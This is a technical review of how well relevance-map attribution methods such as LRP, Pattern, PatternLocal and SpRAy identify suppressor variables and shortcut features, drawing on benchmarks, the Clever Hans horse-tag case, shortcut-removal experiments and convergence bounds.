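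They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. The main score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets higher absolute relevance than a randomly chosen non-signal pixel. A random map scores 0.5.

LRP did moderately well at the higher signal strengths, with either proportional sharing or the αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1). It beat LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across the data and measures how much errors increase. Both levelled off at around 0.6. But LRP gave the upper right blob, which contains only the disturbance, about as much importance as the upper left one. On single images, even the plain gradient did better than LRP.

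Four methods came close to a perfect score at the strongest signal. The simplest, called Pattern, ignores the weights as such and computes how each feature varies with the model's output:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_i, f(x)\big)$$

This gives (1, 0) in the two-feature example with s equal to 1 or −1. Ordinary correlation between each pixel and the model's output, one of the simplest baselines, came next and also beat LRP.

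PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which apply the same idea neuron by neuron, were also among the four. But Wilming and colleagues noticed that these methods' maps for single images looked almost the same as the average map and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues had found that PatternAttribution's maps depend little on a network's later layers. The linear benchmark can't detect that failure because its models have only one layer.

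A companion paper replaces the simulations with algebra. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use two features with correlated Gaussian noise, and only x₁ contains the class signal of ±1. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier has weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

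A method passes if it gives x₂ exactly zero. With the values from one of the paper's plots (s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8), the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature has a slightly larger weight in magnitude. The paper also treats pixel flipping, a removal test, as an attribution method by setting one weight to zero and measuring the increase in squared error. The increase for x₂ is α²c²s₁², or about 0.25 with these values, compared with 1.02 for x₁.

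SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance also give x₂ a nonzero score. Pattern gives it zero, and a plot of the model's average output at each value of x₂ is flat. The methods that pass all use the training data, while most that fail rely mainly on the model.

LRP's result depends on a choice that users rarely think about. Deep Taylor decomposition measures each input from a reference called the root point, $\tilde{x}$. For a single linear neuron that outputs $w^\top x$ and holds relevance R, the rule is

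$$R_i = \frac{w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)}{w^\top x}\,R$$

In the earlier example, a root point of (0, 0) gives the ε-rule's map of (4, −3). A root point of (3, 3), which is the disturbance alone, gives (1, 0). So LRP can in principle ignore a suppressor, but only if someone estimates the disturbance from data first. Wilming and colleagues cite earlier findings that in more complex networks, the choice of root point can produce almost any explanation.

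### Tetromino images

Real networks are not linear, so *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses harder problems built from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes in Tetris. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the classifier has to tell two classes apart using a T shape and an L shape. In the linear task, each class has one shape in a fixed place. The second task multiplies the shape with the background instead of adding it. In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. In the fourth task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.

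The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside the shape carries information about the noise inside it and can act as a suppressor. Classifiers seem to exploit this. On the linear task, a linear model classified 90% of the white-noise images correctly and 100% of the smoothed ones, even though the signal in the smoothed images was weaker.

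Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods, including LRP with default settings. They added four baselines that don't use the model at all: two edge-detection filters, random numbers, and the image itself. One of the scores, importance mass accuracy, is the share of absolute relevance that falls on the true shape F:

$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

One score doesn't penalise a map for highlighting only part of the shape, which is sensible because a network may need only part of it. Another score measures how far relevance would have to move across the image to match the shape.

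Most methods did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on white noise, most clearly when the shape could move. A Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the methods on smoothed backgrounds in both the moving-shape task and the XOR task. In most combinations of task and network, the methods scored fairly similarly, and Clark and colleagues named no overall winner, so their results give no reason to think that LRP avoids the problem. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on the XOR task but lost their advantage once the shape could move.

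The edge filter's success is weaker evidence against attribution methods than it first appears, because the moving-shape task suited the filter. The task needed a strong signal to be learnable, so the shapes had sharp outlines on a smooth background, which are ideal for an edge filter. Even when the filter finds the object, its output doesn't show whether a network uses that object.

The scores also don't distinguish a method that highlights features the network ignores from one that correctly shows the network using a suppressor, since both can score low. Suppose only x₁ is related to the target in both of the small examples above. The faithful map (4, −3) then has an importance mass accuracy of 4/7, or 0.57, and the unfaithful map (0.5, 0.5) has 0.50. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to change the pixels and run the network again.

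### Taking suppressors out of the map

Gjølbye and colleagues extend Pattern to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model with weights w around the input, as LIME does. It then takes training examples near that input, computes the linear model's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for each of them, and measures how each feature varies with that output:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

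Nearby examples count for more than distant ones. The small constant λ stabilises the result. In the example where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the weights are (1, −1), so $\tilde{y}$ is s. The disturbance d doesn't vary with s, so x₂ gets zero.

On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks, but the edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. In another XOR experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse as the share of smoothed noise rose, while PatternLocal stayed about the same.

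They also used brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each, where the task is to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The distance in the table is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The mass error is the share of importance outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Mass error, all regions | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Mass error, scores above 0.9 |
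|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal ranked second to last among nine methods when all regions were counted. When only scores above 0.9 were counted, it had the best distance, but integrated gradients placed less of its importance outside the lesions on average. That result varied greatly between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the high-score comparison more realistic because people tend to look only at the strongest regions. But 83% of PatternLocal's strongest importance fell outside the lesions, partly because it scores whole patches of the image instead of single pixels.

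Tuning probably helped PatternLocal too. Its settings were chosen on validation images by comparing its maps with the correct answers, which a user with a real dataset doesn't have. Several of the competing methods had no settings to tune.

These tests did not include LRP, so the size of the improvement over LRP is unknown. PatternLocal also needs training examples in which each feature means roughly the same thing from one example to the next. Brain scans in a standard position meet this condition, but sentences generally don't, because the fifth word of one review has little to do with the fifth word of another.

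### What should an explanation show?

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation shouldn't mark a feature as important unless the feature has a statistical link to the target. They call this the statistical association property:

$$\text{feature } i \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_i \not\perp Y$$

The symbol on the right means that $X_i$ and the target $Y$ are not independent. The paper lists LRP among the methods that violate the property, on the grounds that LRP's scores reduce to the weights in a linear model. That isn't quite right for the ε-rule, which gives weight times input. But the conclusion holds, because x₂'s score of −3 in the example and its weight of −1 are both nonzero.

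Their argument is based on how people interpret relevance maps. A neuroscientist who sees relevance on a brain region will probably describe that region as linked to the disease. An auditor who finds relevance on a protected attribute such as sex may conclude that the model discriminates, when it may only be using the attribute to correct another measurement. Wilming and colleagues give a similar example in which a disease marker's normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model then uses sex to interpret the marker, and a clinician may wrongly take sex to be a risk factor.

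The defense of LRP is that it explains the model, not the data. By that standard, (4, −3) is the right map, because the network does subtract x₂. A map of (1, 0) would hide the prediction's dependence on x₂, which could be dangerous. If the sensor that supplies x₂ fails and reads zero, the output jumps from 1 to 4.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as changing a feature. Editing x₂ in the input changes the output, but if the disturbance itself changes, both features change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether such a model "uses" the feature at all. A removal test edits the input, so it suits questions about sensor failures, missing data and tampering. It gives little information about what would happen if the patient or the scene were different.

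The statistical association property also has trouble with features that matter only in combination. Gjølbye and colleagues give a problem with three features,

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

where the target is the sign of s₁s₂. They treat x₃ as the suppressor, and PatternLocal correctly gives it zero. But x₁ has no link to the target by itself either, because s₂ is equally likely to make the product positive or negative. The same goes for x₂. Taken literally, the property would forbid giving importance to any of the three. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features that have a link to the target by construction, which works for artificial data but not for a dataset whose construction nobody knows.

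The reply is convincing for debugging a model, where a suppressor belongs in the map. But Haufe and colleagues are right that even a perfectly faithful map can't show by itself which features are related to a disease. A user can keep the map and report alongside it how strongly each highlighted feature is associated with the target in the data. If the association is weak, the feature may be a suppressor or useful only in combination with others, so it would be wrong to call it a predictor in its own right.

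### Planting a shortcut

The correct attribution is usually unknown for a user's own model and data, unlike for artificial images. Users can create a case where it is known by adding a feature, such as a mark in the corner of an image or a fixed phrase in a text, and controlling how it correlates with the target. If one model is trained with the correlation and another without it, their attribution maps should differ in a predictable way.

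*Feature salience* (2026) compares models trained on images where the watermark is correlated with a class, appears equally in all classes, or is absent. The methods include LRP with both the ε-rule and the αβ-rule, using the settings that had exposed the copyright tag in the horse photographs. The measure is the average importance inside the watermarked area divided by the average over the whole image. For example, a watermark that covers 5% of the image and receives 20% of the importance scores 4.

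If maps reflect what a model has learned, the score should be high mainly for the model whose watermark was correlated with a class. The paper's full title states the opposite conclusion, that salience drives the explanations rather than informativeness for the task. This is a serious warning against taking a bright watermark in a map as proof of a shortcut. However, a map that assigns importance to an uninformative watermark may still be faithful, because a network that has never seen a watermark may react to its sharp edges. Checking this also requires measuring how the watermark changes the output.

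Two small networks show why both measurements are necessary. Let x₁ be the real evidence and x₂ the planted feature, which is 0 when absent and 1 when present. Network A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which uses the planted feature. Network B, the earlier example, computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), in which the planted feature cancels out. The table gives the results for x₁ = 1.

| Network | Output without x₂ | Output with x₂ | Relevance of x₂, ε-rule | Relevance of x₂, z⁺-rule |
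|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, relies on x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, ignores x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the ε-rule, the relevance of x₂ rises exactly as much as the output in both networks. Under the z⁺-rule, it also rises in network B, even though the output doesn't change. Someone with only the z⁺ maps could mistake network B for one with a shortcut.

Conservation makes the comparison easier. If no relevance disappears into biases or stabilisers, the changes in all the features' relevance add up to the change in output:

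$$\sum_i \Delta R_i = \Delta f$$

In network B, the z⁺-rule scores x₂ 0.5 too high and x₁ 0.5 too low, so the total is still correct.

A test on film reviews could use a neutral phrase such as "seen on a Tuesday" and run as follows:

1. Add the phrase to most positive reviews and few negative ones, and train a model on them. Train a second model on the same reviews with the phrase spread equally over both classes.
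2. Check that the first model has learned the shortcut, by adding the phrase to negative reviews and seeing whether its predictions become more positive.
3. For each test review, make one copy with the phrase and one with a different neutral phrase of the same length in the same place. Equal length keeps the positions of all the other tokens the same.
4. Record the change in the output logit between the two copies, and the difference in relevance between the two phrases, summed over their tokens.
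5. Compare the two changes review by review, for both models and for each set of propagation rules under consideration.

The second model's training data needs to include the phrase equally often in both classes, so that the model can learn that the phrase is useless for telling them apart. A model trained without the phrase may respond to it unpredictably.

If the second model's output barely changes when the phrase is replaced, but the phrase gets much more relevance than its replacement, the map is highlighting something the model doesn't use. If the first model's output changes a lot but the relevance doesn't, the map fails to show a shortcut. If the second model's output also changes, the relevance on the phrase is justified, and the unexpected behavior is the model's. Mixed or negative reviews make the best test cases, because repeated praise in a strongly positive review may leave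 the phrase with little effect on the output.

The same design can be used to plant a suppressor. Suppose each review includes a line describing how harsh its critic usually is, and harsh and lenient critics see equally good films on average. That line predicts nothing by itself, but it helps the model interpret a word like "decent". The relevance assigned to the line should track how much it changes the output, even though the line is unrelated to the film's quality.

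*Feature salience*, the tetromino benchmark and the lesion scans all use images. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for running such benchmarks automatically, but its text versions were still only planned. Image results may not carry over to text, because a text transformer needs different propagation rules and a phrase doesn't stand out from its surroundings as a watermark does.

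A planted phrase is also easy to find because it sits in one place and always looks the same, while a real shortcut may be a writing style or the lighting of a whole photograph. A rule set that fails to find the phrase is unlikely to do better on anything subtler, but finding it is only weak evidence that the rule set can detect shortcuts spread over the entire input. Planting several kinds of feature, including some that affect many tokens slightly, would make the test harder and closer to real cases.

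## Searching a large dataset for shortcuts

The planted-feature test looks for one shortcut that the user already has in mind. A model trained on a large dataset may have learned others that nobody thought of, and finding those means going through the maps of real inputs. If a share p of the inputs contains a shortcut, the chance that it appears at least once among n randomly chosen maps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

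If a shortcut affects 0.1% of inputs, maps for 100 randomly chosen inputs have about a 9.5% chance of including at least one affected input. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000 maps. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but the number of affected inputs does, rising from 10 in a dataset of ten thousand to 10,000 in one of ten million.

The reader also has to notice the shortcut when a map shows it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a shortcut they missed while inspecting maps from all 20 classes of a photo dataset. If a reader recognises only half of the maps that show a shortcut, the chance of finding it with 100 maps falls to about 5%.

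Averaging all the maps of a class would save reading time but hide rare patterns. A watermark that receives 40% of the relevance in 0.1% of the maps receives only 0.04% in the average. Averaging can also hide common patterns. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, the maps of individual ships highlight a wheelhouse, sails or a bow, while the average map highlights the centre of the image.

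### Clustering the maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few from each group. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every input of interest, for example all the photographs of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the clustering and makes it statistically easier.
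3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to find well-separated groups, and inspect those.

Spectral clustering starts from the similarity of each pair of maps. Delzer and Bender describe a common version, in which maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ have the similarity

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With S for the matrix of similarities and D for the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the next step is to find the eigenvectors of

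$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

that have the smallest eigenvalues. Each map gets one number from each of these eigenvectors. An ordinary clustering method then groups the maps by these few numbers instead of by thousands of pixels.

For example, two of four maps might have their relevance on a horse and the other two on a copyright tag. If the similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs, leaving out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.36, 1.82 and 1.82. The large jump after the second one, called an eigengap, suggests two clusters. The second eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), so its signs separate the horse maps from the tag maps.

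*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to larger datasets. It ranks the classes by their eigengaps, so a person can start with the most suspicious ones. It also plots the eigenvector numbers in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which place similar items close together. Storage is another limit, because a million maps have 10¹² pairwise similarities. Keeping only each map's ten nearest neighbours reduces this to about ten million.

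SpRAy clusters the relevance maps rather than the images, because the model may reach the same answer for different reasons on two similar photographs. Some users cluster both. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) shrinks brain scans and their maps to 2 mm resolution, clusters them and computes a mean map for each cluster.

SpRAy treats pixel maps as similar only if their relevance falls in the same places, so it can split one shortcut into several clusters or miss it when its position varies between images. Clustering relevance from a hidden layer can help, because a single channel may respond to the same feature wherever it appears. Hidden layers can also separate features that overlap in the image, such as a texture and a colour cast.

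### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known shortcut found with LRP comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. But for some horse photographs, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner.

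That corner contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and nobody had noticed that the tags were distinctive of horse images.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs to test whether the classifier relied on the tag, which a map alone could not show. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher-vector classifier much less confident that the image showed a horse, but left the network's output almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector prediction from "car" to "horse". Together, the two edits are strong evidence that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag. Damage to the image from cutting could by itself have lowered the classifier's confidence, but it would not explain why adding a tag changed the prediction for the Ferrari.

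The researchers found the tag by looking at individual maps. They then ran SpRAy on the horse images and got four clusters, one for horses with riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. The tag probably formed two clusters because its position after resizing depends on the image's format. SpRAy formed the clusters automatically, but a person still had to look at each one to see what its images had in common.

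In the deep network, SpRAy also found the shortcut that manual inspection had missed. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The aeroplane maps had large eigengaps, and changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

These two cases are good evidence that SpRAy can find a shortcut that is common within a class, always looks much the same and appears in predictable places. They provide little evidence of whether it can find a shortcut that appears in 0.1% of inputs.

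### Testing SpRAy on small groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a harder task, in which only a few images broke the link between the shortcut and the class. They used five datasets with two classes each.

| Dataset | What the model should use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
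| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer metastases in a tissue sample | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Cell layers around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The shortcut in Follicles occurs naturally. For each of the others, Delzer and Bender built two versions of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the shortcut appears in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. This leaves two minority groups of 10 images each, eight for training and two for validation. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appears in half of one class and 2% of the other, leaving one minority group of 10.

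They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each version. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network correctly classified 99% of the validation images, but in a balanced test set it correctly classified only 9.2% of the images in the group where it did worst.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to label each image as having the shortcut or not. They used a variant of LRP that sends relevance through selected channels, and tried several layers and clustering settings. The table compares the resulting labels with the true ones for the minority groups. The counts are calculated from the group sizes and percentages in the study.

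| Dataset | Minority images that SpRAy labelled correctly | Share of each labelled minority group that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 20% and 58% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels | – |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | No usable labels | – |
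| Camelyon17, symmetric | 8 of 10 in the cancer class; no usable labels for healthy tissue | 73% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 82% |
| Follicles | 70 of 125 and 92 of 114 | 76% and 63% |

The 20% for smiling means SpRAy marked 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, and six of them had one. The Follicles figures may be unreliable because these group sizes don't match those in the study's description of the dataset.

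Even these results depended on a lot of human work. Of the four automatic clustering algorithms, only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, gave usable labels, and only occasionally. Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

### Why SpRAy failed

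Delzer and Bender suggest that ten images may be too varied to form a recognisable pattern when the shortcut is complex, and that clustering algorithms may struggle when one group is 49 times as large as the other. They didn't vary the size of the minority group and the complexity of the shortcut separately, so their experiment can't confirm either cause.

Imbalance can't fully explain SpRAy's errors. SpRAy was nearly perfect on Squares despite minority groups of ten. In asymmetric Camelyon17, it did well on the class split 490 to 10 but got only about 67% of the labels right on the evenly split class, where guessing would get 50%. Something about the colour cast or the network's use of it must have made the groups hard to separate.

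The watermark results surprised Delzer and Bender because SpRAy's original success was finding a tag in horse photographs. But the horse photographs either had a tag or didn't, while every face had a watermark with an opacity anywhere from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a watermark as opaque above 0.5, so faces with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 belong to different groups, although there is no reason for the network to treat them differently.

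SpRAy grouped the Camelyon17 images by a black bar instead of the colour cast, because the few images with the bar all happened to be in the healthy class. For CelebA Blond, it often grouped the faces by background colour. These clusters count as errors when compared with the intended labels, but either feature may have been a real shortcut. Painting over the bar and checking the output would have shown whether the network used it.

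Relevance maps are supposed to show which features the model used, and a model may not use every feature that the true labels record as present in an image. On CelebA Blond, the uncorrected networks classified about 40% of the worst group correctly, compared with 1% to 12% on Squares and CelebA Smiling. The Blond networks may have relied less on gender, in which case faithful maps would not separate men from women very clearly. This can't explain the failure on asymmetric Smiling, where accuracy on the worst group was only 1%.

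Maps that were easier to interpret didn't produce much better clusters. Some CelebA maps were easy to interpret but formed poor clusters, while rougher maps of Squares formed good ones. Good clusters seem to depend on maps being alike within a group and different between groups. The choice of layer had the largest effect. An intermediate layer separated light and dark backgrounds well, while most of the other datasets needed one of the last layers.

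### Repairing the model with SpRAy's labels

Most of the methods that Delzer and Bender used to remove a shortcut need to know which images contain it. They compared five:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO trains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does badly.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in a hidden layer that encodes the shortcut and removes it from every input.
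- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher checks them, and those in which the true class has not changed go into the training data with the correct label.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent. Where there are two numbers, the first is for true group labels and the second is for group labels from SpRAy. CFKD needs no group labels.

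| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
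| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

On the five datasets with both sets of labels, using SpRAy's labels lowered performance by between 1 and 4 percentage points on average. This comparison makes SpRAy look better than it was, because it excludes the other four datasets, where SpRAy's labels were unusable.

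Differences between individual scores are hard to interpret. On symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels were nearly identical, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with one and 86.8% with the other. Delzer and Bender blame the validation data, which contain two images per minority group. A network that gets half of a minority group right has a one in four chance of classifying both images correctly, so a search over many settings will often pick a network that did so by luck.

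CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, but its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data without the shortcut. Bender also helped develop CFKD. DFR had to reuse images that the network had already learned, which its inventors advise against. The results are therefore better evidence of what each method can do with these resources than of which is best in general.

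### Averaging maps over altered copies of one input

The maps of near-identical inputs can differ, which makes them harder to read and possibly harder to cluster. A common remedy is to average the maps of m slightly altered copies of an input, made by shifting its colours or adding random noise. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study how fast such averages converge as m grows.

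Their argument rests on Hoeffding's inequality. If a feature's relevance always lies between $z_l$ and $z_u$, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over m copies differs from its long-run value by at most

$$t = (z_u - z_l)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Four times as many copies therefore halve the bound. This rate is the same for LRP and gradient methods, so the comparison depends on the range $z_u - z_l$. For gradients, the bound on the range is a product of the sizes of the weights in all the layers. For the αβ-rule, the weights drop out. If the backward pass starts with a relevance of one, a network with n layers has the bound

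$$z_u - z_l = \begin{cases} 1 & \beta = 0 \\ 2^{\,n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \beta > 0 \end{cases}$$

The case β = 0 is the z⁺-rule. The γ-rule has a similar bound if the negative contributions to each neuron are less than √γ times the positive ones. The ε-rule's range depends on the weights, so these guarantees don't cover AttnLRP or CP-LRP as people normally use them in language models.

The bounds are loose. With β = 1 and ten layers, the range is almost 800,000. Even for the z⁺-rule, 100 copies guarantee only that a score is within 0.14 of its long-run value with 95% probability. That margin is far larger than the average score in a 224 × 224 pixel image, which is 0.00002.

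The experiments are more useful. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and three trained networks, averaged the maps of two separate sets of copies, and measured the distance between the averages. This distance was about 50 to 38,000 times as large for gradient × input as for the αβ-rules. Much of that gap arises because the methods produce numbers of very different sizes. The table gives the ratio for 50 copies with added noise, after rescaling each average map to the same length. Values above 1 favour LRP.

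| Network | z⁺-rule | αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) | γ-rule (γ = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 7.7 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer | 7.4 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The advantage was smaller with colour changes than with noise. On EfficientNet, the ratio fell to 2.4 for the z⁺-rule and to 0.9 for the αβ-rule, which slightly favours gradient × input. The γ-rule did worse still on the transformer, with a ratio of 0.3. Binder and colleagues did not check whether the networks met the condition for the γ-rule's bound.

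An attribution rule can converge quickly without being faithful. The recipe that assigns the whole score to the first pixel gives almost the same map for every copy, so its average converges immediately. The z⁺-rule converged fastest overall, but its maps hardly depend on a network's later layers. Binder and colleagues use the bound to explain why LRP maps change so little when the weights are random.

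Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from copy to copy. Write the map of copy i as

$$A_i = u + b + e_i$$

where u is the correct attribution, b is an error common to all copies and $e_i$ is noise with a mean of zero. The average tends to u + b. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) ignores x₂ when both inputs are positive, but the z⁺-rule gives x₂ a score of x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂). If x₁ is 1 and half of the copies have x₂ = 0.5 and the other half x₂ = 1.5, the scores are 0.33 and 0.6. Their average approaches 0.47 as the number of copies grows, while the correct score is zero. A smoother map may even make such an error more convincing.

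### Does attribution get worse as the training set grows?

Relevance maps might become less reliable when a model learns from more data, but a search found no experiment that tests this by varying the size of the training set and scoring LRP maps against a known answer. Delzer and Bender kept the training set at 800 images for every dataset except Follicles. The linear suppressor benchmark used 1,000 images per dataset and the tetromino benchmark used 40,000, but comparing them would not isolate the effect of training-set size because their images, tasks and networks also differ.

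A change in the model is one possible cause of a lower score after training on more data. With few examples, the model might rely heavily on a watermark, and with many, it might learn to recognise the object. Relevance on the watermark should then fall. If the test scores maps by how strongly they highlight the watermark, the score would drop even though the map is no worse.

More data can also lower a score by improving the model. In the earlier suppressor example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the target. A model trained on few examples may use only x₁, the informative feature, which then receives all the relevance. With more data, the model may learn to subtract x₂. At the input (4, 3), the ε-rule then gives (4, −3), and the share of absolute relevance on x₁ drops from 100% to 57%. Both maps are faithful, and the second model is better.

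The test examples may also have changed, because a larger dataset often comes from more sources and contains more unusual inputs, and its test set usually does too. Maps for those inputs might be worse even with the same model and method. The maps have become less faithful only if the relevance follows the model's behaviour less closely on the same inputs.

An experiment could separate these causes by planting a feature in a large dataset and training the same architecture on nested subsets of, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The correlation between the planted feature and the class and the number of training steps would both stay fixed, the latter because longer training alone might change the maps. Each size would need several random seeds.

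Every model would then go through the planted-feature test on the same inputs. The gap between the change in the feature's relevance and the change in the model's output, |ΔR − Δf|, shows how closely the relevance map tracks the model's behavior. Models trained on more data may rely on the feature less, so the fairest comparison is between models with a similar Δf. Running the same models on a second, more varied test set would show how much the results depend on the choice of test examples.

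If 1% of the examples break the correlation, a dataset of 1,000 has 10 exceptions and a dataset of 100,000 has 1,000. The larger set has more examples that push the model away from the shortcut, and it gives SpRAy more maps from which to form a cluster. Training some models with a fixed share of exceptions and others with a fixed number would separate the effect of the number of exceptions from that of dataset size. It would also test whether SpRAy failed because a group had only ten images or because those images made up just 2% of their class.

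## Reading relevance maps on long inputs

A longer input makes each relevance map bigger. A sentence from a film review has perhaps 20 tokens, but a model that completes a task by calling tools may read more than 10,000 before writing its next token, and LRP scores each of them. The main comparisons of AttnLRP and CP-LRP used single sentences, film reviews and passages of about 500 tokens, so they can't show whether the highest-scoring tokens still mark the right text in a prompt twenty times as long.

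### What changes as the input grows

Attention weights add up to one, so each extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token's attention logit is 5 higher than those of its n − 1 rivals, which are all equal. Its weight is

$$A = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

which is 0.60 among 100 tokens and about 0.015 among 10,000. To keep a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 tokens, its lead would have to grow from 5 to 9.6. This is arithmetic about an imaginary attention head, not a measurement. Trained models may well produce larger leads on long inputs.

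If all the tokens have the same value, CP-LRP's relevance shares equal the attention weights, so the token's share also falls from 60% to 1.5%. But it still gets 148 times as much relevance as each rival, so it ranks first in both inputs, and a heatmap scaled to its largest score would look almost the same at both lengths. Summing the relevance reveals the change, because the rivals' combined share rises from 40% in the short input to 98.5% in the long one.

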